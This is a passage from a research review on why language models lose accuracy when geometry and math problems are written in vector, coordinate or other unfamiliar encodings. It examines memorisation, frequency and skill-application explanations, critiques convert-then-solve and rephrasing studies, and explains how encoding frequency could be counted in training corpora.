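Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. For the triangle with legs of 5 and 12, the total is 0.70 + 1.08 = 1.78. With legs of 50 and 120, it is 3.78, because each extra digit adds 1.

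When they adjusted for this total, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The table shows these four models' odds of a correct answer on a variant, relative to their odds on the original. A value of 1 would mean no difference.

| Model | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 0.50 | 0.58 |
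| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Larger numbers seem to explain a good part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini. The estimates for the two Gemma models hardly changed, but they were already close to the significance threshold, so a small change pushed them past it. These results don't establish that larger numbers fully account for the drop in all four models.

Phi-2 is a clearer case. When it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, it solved 63.0 percent of the originals and 66.6 percent of the variants. Phi-2's drop, the largest in the study, therefore seems to come mainly from arithmetic rather than memory of the original problems. Długosz and colleagues attribute the drop to patterns learned from training data in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, where they found no other explanation. All 20 models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results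 may not apply to current models.

A comparison of original and rewritten problems has to check that the rewriting didn't make them harder. This is easy to overlook in geometry, where changing the encoding keeps the answer the same but can introduce new numbers. The triangles with vertices (0, 0), (5, 0), (0, 12) and (−37, 48), (−32, 48), (−37, 60) have the same shape, but the second takes more arithmetic. The regression in GeoRepEval adjusts for prompt length and symbol density, but not for the size of the numbers.

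### How much of the geometry gap memory could explain

If the published problems were in prose, the coordinate and vector versions were both new to the models, so memory of the prose wording would have given prose the same advantage over both. But the models lost only about 4 points on average with coordinates, compared with about 7 with vectors. Unless coordinates are easier than prose for some other reason, memory could explain at most about 4 of the 7 points.

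The results for individual problems support the same conclusion. In 209 cases across the eleven models, a model solved a problem in prose but not in vectors. In 97 of those cases, it also solved the coordinate version. The model evidently didn't need the published wording to solve those problems, so there is no need to assume that it remembered them.

How well this view fits varies between models. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost about as much with coordinates as with vectors, as memory of prose problems would predict. GPT-OSS did slightly better with coordinates than with prose, but lost 5 points with vectors. All of this assumes that the original problems were in prose. If many of them were in coordinates, memory could have raised the coordinate scores too, and the limit of 4 points would not hold.

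A program generated all the problems in Atta-Duncan's study, so memory of particular problems is also a poor explanation for gaps there, such as Mistral Small 4's 28-point loss on converted units.

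## The view that models have the skill but fail to apply it to unfamiliar encodings

A model that can find the area of a right triangle from its legs already has a way to solve the vector version. It only has to identify AB = 5*i* and AC = 12*j* as perpendicular sides of length 5 and 12 and calculate ½ × 5 × 12. On this view, the solving method is the same in every encoding, and models fail on vectors because they misread the problem, don't recognize it as one they can solve, or start a long vector calculation when an easier method would do.

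Jawandhia and colleagues favor this view for the stronger models in their geometry benchmark. Their main evidence is that these models did far better when they had to convert each problem to prose before solving it.

### How this differs from the frequency hypothesis

In its simplest form, the view says that a model solves vector problems only by translating them:

accuracy on vectors = *t* × accuracy on prose

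Here *t* is the share of vector problems that the model translates correctly, and the formula assumes that the model is equally likely to translate easy and hard problems correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 60 percent on prose and 46 percent on vectors, so *t* would be about 0.77. If the model translated every problem correctly, the gap would disappear even if the model got no better at geometry.

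People who cite the frequency hypothesis usually mean that models have had too little practice at solving vector problems. But rarity could also affect *t*, because a model that has seen little vector text might translate it badly and still be good at geometry. Rarity would then still explain the gap, but the model would lack skill at translating rather than solving. Learning to translate might also take much less vector text than learning to solve every kind of vector problem from scratch.

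Research on multilingual reasoning offers a parallel, because translating a problem changes its wording but not its content or answer. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) divides the task into three stages at which a model could fail: understanding the input, reasoning in the model's dominant language (often English or Chinese), and writing the answer in the user's language.

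*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) isolates the first stage. It tests models fine-tuned to reason in one particular language on questions in that language and in English. Each model kept reasoning in its own training language, so only the input changed. English questions raised the Swahili model's accuracy about four times as much as they did for the models trained in three European languages. The paper's explanation combines the two views. The underlying Qwen3 model was probably pretrained on much less Swahili, and its internal representations of Swahili are probably further from the English-like ones in which it reasons. Qwen3's developers have not disclosed its mix of languages, so the claim about pretraining is an inference.

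### The convert-then-solve test

In convert-then-solve, the model rewrites a coordinate or vector problem in Euclidean prose, then solves the rewritten problem in a second pass. Jawandhia and colleagues tried this on six of their eleven models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on vector problems rose from 45 to 97 percent, and they take this as confirmation that the model could already solve the underlying problems.

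But Gemini's accuracy on the prose versions also rose, from 58 to 95 percent, and those problems needed no conversion. The prose gain can therefore serve as a rough control. The table shows accuracy in percent, before and after, with the gains in points:

| Model | Prose | Vectors | Prose gain | Vector gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 → 94 | 46 → 96 | 34 | 50 | 16 |
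| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 → 95 | 45 → 97 | 37 | 52 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 → 77 | 23 → 78 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45 → 91 | 35 → 88 | 46 | 53 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 → 87 | 72 → 86 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 21 → 23 | 13 → 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 38 points on vectors and 29 points on prose, where there was nothing to convert. The gain on prose was about three-quarters as large as the gain on vectors.

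Even the remaining 9 points may overstate the benefit of conversion. The models had more failures to fix in vectors than in prose, so a general improvement could help more with vectors. Gemini's failure rate on prose fell from 42 to 5 percent, a reduction of 88 percent. The same reduction in vector failures would have brought its vector accuracy to about 93 percent, but it reached 97. That leaves roughly 4 points for conversion, or about six problems in a set of 158. The same calculation leaves about 4 points each for Claude Haiku and Qwen, 2 for GPT-OSS, 1 for LLaMA and −1 for DeepSeek.

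It isn't clear which calculation is more accurate, because a general improvement might add the same number of points in each encoding, remove the same share of failures, or do neither. Under either calculation, the 52-point rise doesn't measure how much conversion helped Gemini.

Jawandhia and colleagues also conclude that the method doesn't help low-capacity models, but their only evidence is LLaMA 3.1 8B. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is slightly smaller and which their appendix also places among the weakest models, gained 55 points on vectors and 62 on coordinates. LLaMA may be too weak at geometry to benefit, but it may also have converted the problems badly or had trouble with the output rules. The paper doesn't report how many conversions were correct.

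Converting a problem can also solve part of it. To turn the vertices (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 12) into "a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12", a model has to find two lengths and a right angle, and then only a simple formula remains. Conversion could therefore help because it organizes the solution better rather than because the new encoding is more familiar. For three general points in space, however, finding the side lengths alone takes 27 operations, compared with 22 for the whole vector method. If conversion also helped on problems like that, the reason could not be that it reduces the work.

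Finally, even if a model could convert the problems, that would not rule out the frequency hypothesis. The model would be able to read vector notation but might still have had too little practice with cross products. Jawandhia and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a shortage of vector geometry in the training data.

### What else could have raised the scores

Repeating a problem can help a model even when the problem is unchanged. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models each prompt twice in a row. Most language models process text from left to right, so they can't use later words when processing earlier ones. With a repeated prompt, they can use the whole first copy when processing each word of the second. When models answered without written reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations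 of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods did not help.

When models reasoned step by step, however, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 combinations and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that models already repeat parts of the question when they reason. The models in GeoRepEval also wrote out their reasoning in the direct test, so a second reading probably explains little of a 37-point rise on prose.

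Rewriting a problem doesn't seem to be enough either. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote problems at random, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. When they chose problems and rewrites with a rule learned from a separate set, accuracy on the rewritten problems rose by 11.0 points. The form of a problem can matter, but the benefit depended on matching the rewrite to the problem. Four of the six GeoRepEval models gained 34 to 46 points on prose, and these gains look too large to come from restating the problem.

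Extra reasoning is a more plausible explanation. In the direct test, the models had to fit their reasoning into one JSON field with no literal line breaks, while the two-pass method gave them more room to reason. Jawandhia and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts that encourage reasoning might reduce the gaps, but they didn't test any.

The scoring may also have differed between the two tests. The paper proves that a model must give matching answers in all three encodings at least as often as it gives three correct ones, because three correct answers to the same problem match. The direct results follow this rule, but the convert-then-solve results for five of the six models break it. Claude Haiku was right in all three encodings on 91.8 percent of problems but gave matching answers on only 74.1 percent. Perhaps the graders accepted both 1/2 and 0.5 as correct, while the check for matching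 answers treated them as different. If the graders were also more lenient in the convert-then-solve test than in the direct one, part of the rise comes from the grading rather than the models.

The results reduce an earlier doubt about the benchmark. Claude Haiku failed 40 percent of the prose problems in the first test but matched the answer key on 94 percent of the prose problems in the second. Unless the key changed between tests, errors in the key can't explain most of the failures in the first.

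A better control would also use two passes, but the model would restate each problem in its original encoding before solving it. Any extra time, reasoning or change in grading would be the same in both procedures, so the difference between their results would show the effect of changing the encoding.

A pilot in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to this design. It used 100 advanced problems with altered variable names and added a short hint to rename the variables clearly. OpenAI's o3 scored 48 percent without the hint and 58 percent with it, though the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.077). A longer instruction, which also asked for a written summary of the renaming, raised accuracy only to 53 percent. The pilot covered only problems with altered names, so it can't show whether the hint would also have helped with the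 original problems.

### Rephrasing failed problems

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, argue that models often have the mathematics they need but apply the wrong method when a problem has an unfamiliar sentence structure. They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of school word problems. For each problem a model got wrong, they found the most grammatically similar problem it got right. LLaMA-3 8B then rewrote the failed problem to follow the pattern of the solved one, and the original model tried again.

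The table shows the results on GSM8K, in percent. The last column is the share of each model's failures that turned into correct answers:

| Model | Original accuracy | After rephrasing | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 84.5 | 88.9 | 28 |
| LLaMA 8B | 75.4 | 83.3 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 59.7 | 22 |
| Gemma 7B | 37.8 | 46.0 | 13 |
| Granite 7B | 24.0 | 35.7 | 15 |

With rephrasing, the two strongest models solved the largest shares of the problems they had originally got wrong, as we would expect if rephrasing helps mainly when a model already has the skill. But every model still failed on at least two-thirds of the problems it had originally got wrong.

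Accuracy in this experiment could only go up, because the researchers rephrased only the failed problems. Suppose any rewording reversed 20 percent of a model's results. A model with 50 percent accuracy would now solve a fifth of the problems it had failed, and its accuracy would appear to rise to 60 percent. If the researchers also reworded the problems it had solved, it would fail a fifth of those, and its accuracy would stay at 50 percent. Williamson and colleagues don't report a comparison with ordinary paraphrases, so it isn't clear how much the familiar pattern mattered.

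They also measured complexity rather than familiarity. Their score combines the effort of linking words that are far apart, the number of unfinished phrases a reader has to keep in mind, and the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs. "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" has five such words. Longer problems tend to score higher because the final score includes the total number of these words, although the researchers describe it as independent of length.

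On GSM8K, the problems that models got wrong scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than those they got right. Longer problems often need more steps, so this also fits the view that some problems simply take more work. Every version in the experiment was in prose, so only the wording changed, not the encoding. The experiment suggests that some failures are easy to reverse, but it doesn't show how many of the failures in vectors are.

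### Recognizing a familiar theorem

A model that has learned a result may also fail to recognize it in another form. *TREAT* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested this by rewriting the conditions of named theorems. For example, *a* ≤ *b* can become "*b* = *a* + *s* for some *s* ≥ 0" or "the minimum of (*b* − *a* − *s*)² over *s* ≥ 0 is zero". The models received only the rewritten statement and had to name the theorem.

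The test had 960 statements, six for each of 160 theorems. GPT-5.4 Pro named the right theorem for 60.7 percent of them, Gemma 3 12B for 52.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 52.5 percent. GPT-OSS 120B did so for only 11.2 percent, mostly because it often named no theorem at all.

All six models had reported knowing all 160 theorems in their standard form. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation, but Mazdarani and Toxtli did not independently score that knowledge or measure how often the models could name a theorem from its standard condition. GPT-5.4 Pro's 39 percent failure rate therefore doesn't measure an encoding gap, because some theorems might also be hard to identify from their standard conditions.

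They then gave three of the models another attempt when the first response named no theorem or broke the required format. The table shows accuracy in percent, with either a plain retry or a hint about the theorem's area of mathematics:

| Model | First attempt | Plain retry | Retry with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.9 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8 | 60.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.0 | 58.3 | 63.1 |

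The plain retry is a control that the convert-then-solve test lacks, and it greatly changes the interpretation. Qwen gained 31 points with the hint and 28 with the plain retry. About 25 percent of its first responses had broken the format, so most of that gain could have come from fixing them. For the two Gemma models, the hint added about 9 and 5 points beyond the plain retry.

A second attempt can also encourage guessing. To check for this, the researchers included 960 invalid statements for which the model should name no theorem. With the hint, Gemma 3 12B named no theorem for any of them, but Gemma 3 27B named one for 329. The smaller model's gain is therefore better evidence of knowledge it had failed to use.

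The models could still have needed help because the rewritten forms were rare in their training data. Mazdarani and Toxtli note that they can't determine whether these forms appeared in pretraining. Some forms may also take more work to convert back to the original conditions. Average accuracy across the six models was 37.9 percent on conditions rewritten as optimization problems and about 45 percent on those rewritten as counting problems.

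### Shared neurons for arithmetic

If models use the same method in different encodings, the same internal parts should be active. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for these shared parts in three Llama models, using one-step calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. The largest model, Llama-3-8B, correctly multiplied 96.9 percent of 2,520 pairs of numbers in code, 75.4 percent in symbols and 65.3 percent in word problems.

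The study examined neurons, units inside a model whose activations (numerical outputs) change with the input. To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers replaced activations with values from a different problem and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. They did this separately for each encoding and identified the neurons that ranked highly in all three. Disabling these shared neurons quickly degraded the models' arithmetic, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

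Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one encoding and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activity in the same neurons, not from separate neurons for each encoding.

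However, the copied activations may have contained the answer. The shared neurons are in the model's later layers, and many respond to features of the result, such as its size or digit pattern. Copying their activity from a successful attempt could have supplied the result that the failed attempt lacked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the last stage of arithmetic is shared, but weaker evidence about where the failures began.

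An earlier study cited by Naganna and colleagues found a small set of connections that carries the numbers to the end of a plain arithmetic prompt, but these connections were not enough for word problems or code. The two results fit the idea of a shared mechanism for arithmetic with different routes leading to it, and failures could arise on one of those routes.

This idea is harder to extend to geometry. Multiplication is the same operation in symbols and in a story, but the usual methods for the triangle problem use different operations for the prose and vector versions. Even if the same neurons handle 5 × 12 in both, a model could still make sign errors in a cross product. To use the prose method on the vector version, the model would have to identify the cross product as unnecessary.

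Other work suggests that some knowledge depends on how it is presented. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that internal signals distinguishing true statements from false ones became less reliable after superficial changes to the statements, even for models that usually answered correctly in a standard test. A model can therefore answer correctly in one form without having robust knowledge. The paper also reports that pretraining coverage didn't appear to explain why knowledge of some subjects was more robust than knowledge of others, which is a problem for the frequency hypothesis too.

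### Learning a method from different kinds of text

Training data written in one encoding may help a model with problems written in another. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that most affected the responses of two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a response would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. They calculated these estimates for 5 million pretraining documents, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model.

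One of the mathematical tasks was to find the slope of a line through two points. Documents that made the solution to one slope question more probable tended to do the same for slope questions with other numbers. Many of the most influential documents explained the method:

slope = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Some documents gave the method for calculating a slope as a formula, and others gave it as computer code, including a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

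For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. This is evidence against the idea that models solve even simple mathematics mainly by remembering particular problems.

If JavaScript functions in the training data help a model find slopes, counting only mathematics exercises misses some of the relevant data. Graphics code or physics texts could likewise help with vector geometry. A rare encoding would then do less harm than one would expect from its share of geometry problems, provided the model connects the notation with the method.

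The study didn't directly test that connection, because it didn't compare the same question in several encodings. Its sample of 5 million documents was only a small part of the pretraining data, and the researchers left out the fine-tuning data. To check whether the slope questions were correlated just because they looked alike, they used similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation there. But some of the correlation between the mathematical questions seemed to come from the formatting of the reasoning steps.

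### Training models on several question formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to answer consistently. They turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, with three wordings in each format. They counted a question as solved in a given format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. None of the test questions appeared in the training data in any format.

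These are answer formats rather than problem encodings, and they differ in difficulty. A guess has a 50 percent chance of being right on a true-or-false question, for example, while an open-ended question offers no options. The experiment is still useful because it compares training in several formats with extra training in just one. The table shows the results for GLM4-9B, in percent:

| Training | Solved in all four formats | Solved in at least one | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended accuracy |
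|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.08 | 76.69 | 47.69 | 26.60 |
| Multiple choice only | 12.09 | 81.57 | 53.20 | 26.57 |
| All formats for a random 30% of questions | 16.95 | 90.41 | 51.56 | 30.66 |
| All formats for every question | 19.61 | 92.22 | 52.65 | 34.21 |

The multiple-choice training used as many examples as the 30 percent version, while the full version used about twice as many, so the fair comparison is between 12.09 and 16.95 percent. Extra multiple-choice practice made the model better at multiple choice but did not increase the number of questions it solved in all four formats. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 6.69 percent before training, 6.80 percent after multiple-choice training and 13.02 percent after the 30 percent version.

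GLM4-9B became more consistent across formats as well as more accurate. Of the questions it got right in fill-in-the-blank, its hardest format, it also got 49 percent right in the other three formats before training and 60 percent after full training.

Since the test questions were new, the training probably didn't supply most of the facts needed to answer them. Liu and colleagues interpret the improvement as better access to knowledge the model already had, but some of the improvement may have come from learning how to respond to these particular formats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of tests, full training raised open-ended accuracy by only 1.2 points.

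If training on a format removes a gap, that doesn't show that too little pretraining on the format caused the gap. Extra training can help when a format is hard as well as when it is rare, as it might have done for Charton and Narayanan's models in odd number bases. Post-training could also have caused the gap. A model post-trained mostly on multiple choice might answer open-ended questions badly even if its pretraining corpus contained plenty of them.

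The amount of training needed to close a gap is also evidence of whether the model already had the skill. When Liu and colleagues used all four formats for 10 percent of the training questions, the share of questions that GLM4-9B solved in all four rose from 12.08 to 16.15 percent. That was more than half of the gain from using all four formats for every training question. This quick improvement suggests the model was learning to use existing knowledge, but a model might also learn quickly from its first few thousand examples of a format it had almost never seen.

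For geometry, a more direct experiment would train a model to translate between vectors and prose without showing it any solutions. If its accuracy on vector problems then rose to match its accuracy on prose problems, poor translation would be the likely problem, though the experiment wouldn't show whether rarity had caused it. If the model translated well but the gap remained, it would probably need to practice vector calculations or learn to switch to prose methods when those are easier.

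## Whether the frequency of an encoding can be counted

The frequency hypothesis assumes that vector geometry was rarer than prose geometry in training, but nobody appears to have published how much of each any model was trained on. Even with full access to the data, counting would be difficult because there is no single string to search for.

### The many ways to write a vector

Side AB of the triangle runs 5 units along the horizontal axis. The table shows five ways to write it, two of them in LaTeX, and what else a search for each form would find.

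| Form | Side AB | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | `\vec{AB}` | Forces and electric fields in physics |
| Bold letter | `\mathbf{v}` | Matrices and sets of numbers |
| Components | 5*i* | The complex number 5*i* |
| Bracketed pair | (5, 0) | The point (5, 0) |
| Words | "the vector from A to B" | For "vector" alone, disease-carrying insects and computer graphics |

The bracketed pair is probably the hardest to count, because the coordinate encoding writes point B exactly the same way. Only the surrounding sentences show which encoding a page uses.

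Most of these forms also have variants. An arrow can be written as `\vec{AB}` or `\overrightarrow{AB}`, and the *i* with a hat in GeoRepEval can be written as `\hat{i}`, `\hat i` or the single character î. A narrower search gives fewer false matches but misses more real ones. Nearly every page with `\vec{AB} \times \vec{AC}` is probably about geometry, but a search for that string would miss the same product for a triangle called PQR.

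Geometry problems written in prose are even harder to find, because "a right triangle has legs of length 5 and 12" contains only ordinary words and numbers. The hypothesis is about the relative frequency of the two encodings, so counting only vectors would not be enough to test it.

### What a search tool counts

Infini-gram mini, the search tool that Xu and colleagues used to look for test problems in 46 terabytes of text, can count a short string such as `\vec{AB}` in under half a second. It uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two entries that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so the tool can count them by finding only where that block starts and ends. Compressed, the list takes up 44 percent as much space as the text.

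Matches are byte for byte, so a search for `\vec{AB}` misses `\overrightarrow{AB}`. A researcher could add up the counts for many variants, but the list of variants would probably be incomplete. The total can also include the same vector twice, since `\vec{AB} = 5\hat{i}` matches searches for both arrows and hats. The original infini-gram indexes tokens instead of bytes, which makes searches less flexible.

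The tool also counts occurrences rather than problems. A set of lecture notes with 300 arrows adds 300 to the total, and a forum question with one arrow adds 1. The tool can retrieve the matching documents, so a researcher could read a random sample to estimate how many matches are false, but not how many vectors the search missed.

An index is also useful only if it covers what the model was trained on. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses a ready-made index of the Dolma v1.7 corpus to study OLMo 2 models. But *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying training documents, lists a different collection, DCLM-Baseline, as the source of OLMo 2's web text. A count of vectors in Dolma v1.7 would therefore be only a rough estimate of the count in OLMo 2's training data.

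### Sorting pages by topic and type

A classifier can use context that an exact search ignores. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) use a tool called WebOrganizer to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. They defined the categories and had large Llama models label sample pages, 80,000 of them with the 405-billion-parameter version. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

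WebOrganizer's statistics can't show how common each encoding of the triangle problem is. Its formats are types of page, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, so a tutorial that gives the problem in prose and one that gives it in vectors would have the same format. They would probably have the same topic too, because WebOrganizer puts all of mathematics under Science & Technology.

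Wettig and colleagues also had an algorithm group pages by similarity, without predefined categories. The groups matched their topics much better than their formats, even with 576 groups instead of 24. This suggests that automatic grouping would not separate prose geometry from vector geometry, since both have the same topic. It would be more promising to define the encodings and train a classifier to recognize them, much as Wettig and colleagues did for page types.

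### Equations that disappear before training

Software has to turn web pages into plain text before a model can be trained on them, and it often loses or damages the equations. Even a perfect count of vectors on the web would therefore not measure how many appear in the training data.

Counting LaTeX equations on the web requires identifying them, and *OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos et al., 2023) explains why that is difficult. Most mathematics on the web relies on MathJax, a script that draws equations when a browser opens the page. The stored page contains only the LaTeX, usually between dollar signs, and most dollar signs on the web have nothing to do with equations. Paster and colleagues therefore looked for other clues, such as the script's name or common LaTeX commands. About 7 percent of the documents in their dataset had mathematics in images, where the LaTeX is available only if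 the image's address or description includes it.

General-purpose tools can do much worse. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trafilatura, a popular one, discards the HTML elements that mark mathematics. If software dropped the equations from the vector version of the triangle problem, the remaining text would be "In triangle ABC, and. Find the area", while the prose version would lose nothing. Bad extraction probably makes vectors rarer in training data than on the web, which would support the frequency hypothesis, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

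Damaged equations can also create false matches. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh et al., 2025) compares several extractions of a physics page about how fast ice melts in a cool box. Two earlier datasets kept only a bold equals sign, `\boldsymbol{=}`, from the formula for heat flow. A search for bold symbols would count it as a possible vector, although the page has no vectors.

### Whether better extraction improves accuracy

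Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of extraction fairly directly. They continued training a model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They extracted the pages with Trafilatura, either as usual or after converting the equations into text that Trafilatura would keep. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 11.2 percent before this training, 22.0 percent after training with ordinary extraction, and 23.8 percent after training with the equations preserved, so most of the improvement came without preserving the equations.

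Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report larger gains from a more thorough process. They extracted pages with a text-based browser that keeps equations, then had the language model Phi-4 clean up the text and convert all the notation to LaTeX. To test the result, they continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the mathematics dataset under comparison. The table shows the size of each dataset in billions of tokens and the model's accuracy in percent:

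| Dataset | Size | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 | 29.2 | 71.4 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 15.1 | 34.0 | 73.5 |
| FineMath-4+ | 9.6 | 35.8 | 76.0 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 52.3 | 40.6 | 76.3 |

These datasets differed in several ways besides notation. The data processing for Phi-4 removed menus and other clutter and corrected typing errors. The new dataset kept computer code that earlier ones had often lost, and its pages were separately filtered for quality and deduplicated.

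Dataset size may have mattered too. With about 30 billion tokens of mathematics in each run, the model would have gone through FineMath-4+ about three times but wouldn't have finished Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ once. Repetition can't explain all the differences between datasets, though. In longer runs with about 90 billion tokens of mathematics, the model scored 44.2 percent on MATH with a larger version of the Nemotron dataset and 31.6 percent with MegaMath-Web, and both datasets were large enough to avoid repeats.

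The gain over FineMath-4+ was 4.8 points on MATH but only 0.3 on GSM8K, whose word problems contain few formulas. We would expect this if better notation helped, but accuracy on MATH also had more room to rise. Neither study reports results for vector problems separately, so these gains don't show that adding vector notation would close the gap in geometry.

### Filters, duplicates and rewritten text

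After extraction, developers choose which pages to keep. Paster and colleagues used a classifier that estimates, from a page's ordinary words, how likely the page is to be mathematical. They kept a page with a probability above 0.17 if the software had found LaTeX on it, and above 0.8 if it had not. This rule favours a page of vector geometry with intact equations over a page of geometry written in plain prose.

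But a filter can also lower the share of vectors. Paster and colleagues warn that badly extracted equations make a page look like poor text, so a filter may remove the whole page. The quality classifier behind Nemotron-CC-Math favours material for middle and high schools, which could also lower the share if most pages about vectors are more advanced. Overall, the filters could raise or lower the ratio of vectors to prose, and the effect probably differs between corpora.

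Removing duplicates also changes the totals. Zhou and colleagues tried six settings on web pages from 2014, and the amount of text left ranged from 16 to 30 billion tokens. If websites copy prose exercises more often than vector exercises, stricter settings would bring the counts of the two encodings closer together.

Developers may then train on some of the remaining text several times, as the Olmo 3 team did with its mathematical web pages. Ettinger and colleagues released both the pools of cleaned source text for Olmo 3, with 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, and the mixes that the models trained on. A researcher should count encodings in the mixes, because a page repeated four times in training appears only once in the pool.

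Some training text was never on the web. Language models wrote about 17 percent of MegaMath, including Python translations of other computer code and questions and answers based on web pages. Such rewriting can change the notation as well as the wording, and it can fail badly. In the part of MegaMath that language models had refined, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a page that repeats "The angle will be calculated and displayed" over and over. That repetition would inflate a count of geometry terms.

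### Which models would allow a count

A developer can release a model's weights, the numbers it learned, without releasing the text it learned from. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclosed about pretraining for 41 models. Of the 27 models with open weights but no full release of their data, 23 came with adequate information about corpus size, but none came with an adequate breakdown by subject area. The other 14 were more fully open, and the data for all of them counted as replicable in the audit. Only three came with a breakdown by subject area, but researchers could make their own for the rest.

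Jawandhia and colleagues label seven of their eleven models "open", but the label refers to access to the models, not their training data. The encoding gap has therefore been measured only on models for which outsiders can't count how often an encoding appears in the training data.

The obvious solution is to run the GeoRepEval problems on a model with public data. Several would do:

- OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which have public data for pretraining, midtraining and post-training.
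- Apertus 1.5, an open model from a Swiss project. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) states that all the training datasets are available to download, and the release includes post-training data.
- Instella-MoE, trained on AMD hardware. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of data mixtures for its training stages, along with a saved copy of the model from each major stage.

Ettinger and colleagues also describe Marin and K2-V2 as fully open.

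To show a gap between encodings, the model must also solve some of the problems but not nearly all of them. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2 percent on MATH, so it might solve nearly all the school geometry problems in every encoding. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct scores 49.2 percent and may be a better choice. Earlier checkpoints of Olmo 3 could also work, and comparing them would show whether the gap changes during training.

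### What a defensible count would need

First, people would have to label a sample of documents by hand, using written rules. The rules would have to specify whether a physics problem about forces counts as vector geometry, and how to label a page that solves the same problem in two encodings. The labels should apply to individual problems and solutions where possible, because one page can contain dozens. A classifier trained on this sample could then label the rest of the corpus.

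The classifier's errors matter a great deal because vector geometry is probably rare. Let *p* be the true share of documents with vector geometry, *r* the share of those that the classifier finds, and *f* the share of other documents that it flags by mistake. Then:

share flagged = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose one document in 10,000 contains vector geometry. A classifier that finds 95 percent of these and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others looks excellent, but it would flag about 0.109 percent of the corpus:

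0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00109

That estimate is about 11 times the true share, and more than nine in ten of the flagged documents would be false matches. If a researcher first narrowed the corpus to mathematical pages, and one in 100 of those contained vector geometry, the same classifier would overestimate the share by only about 5 percent.

Researchers can also correct for false matches by checking a random sample of the flagged documents. In the first example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 87 true matches, enough to estimate the total number of correctly flagged documents to within about 20 percent. Estimating how many the classifier missed would take more work, because those documents would be scattered among far more unflagged ones.

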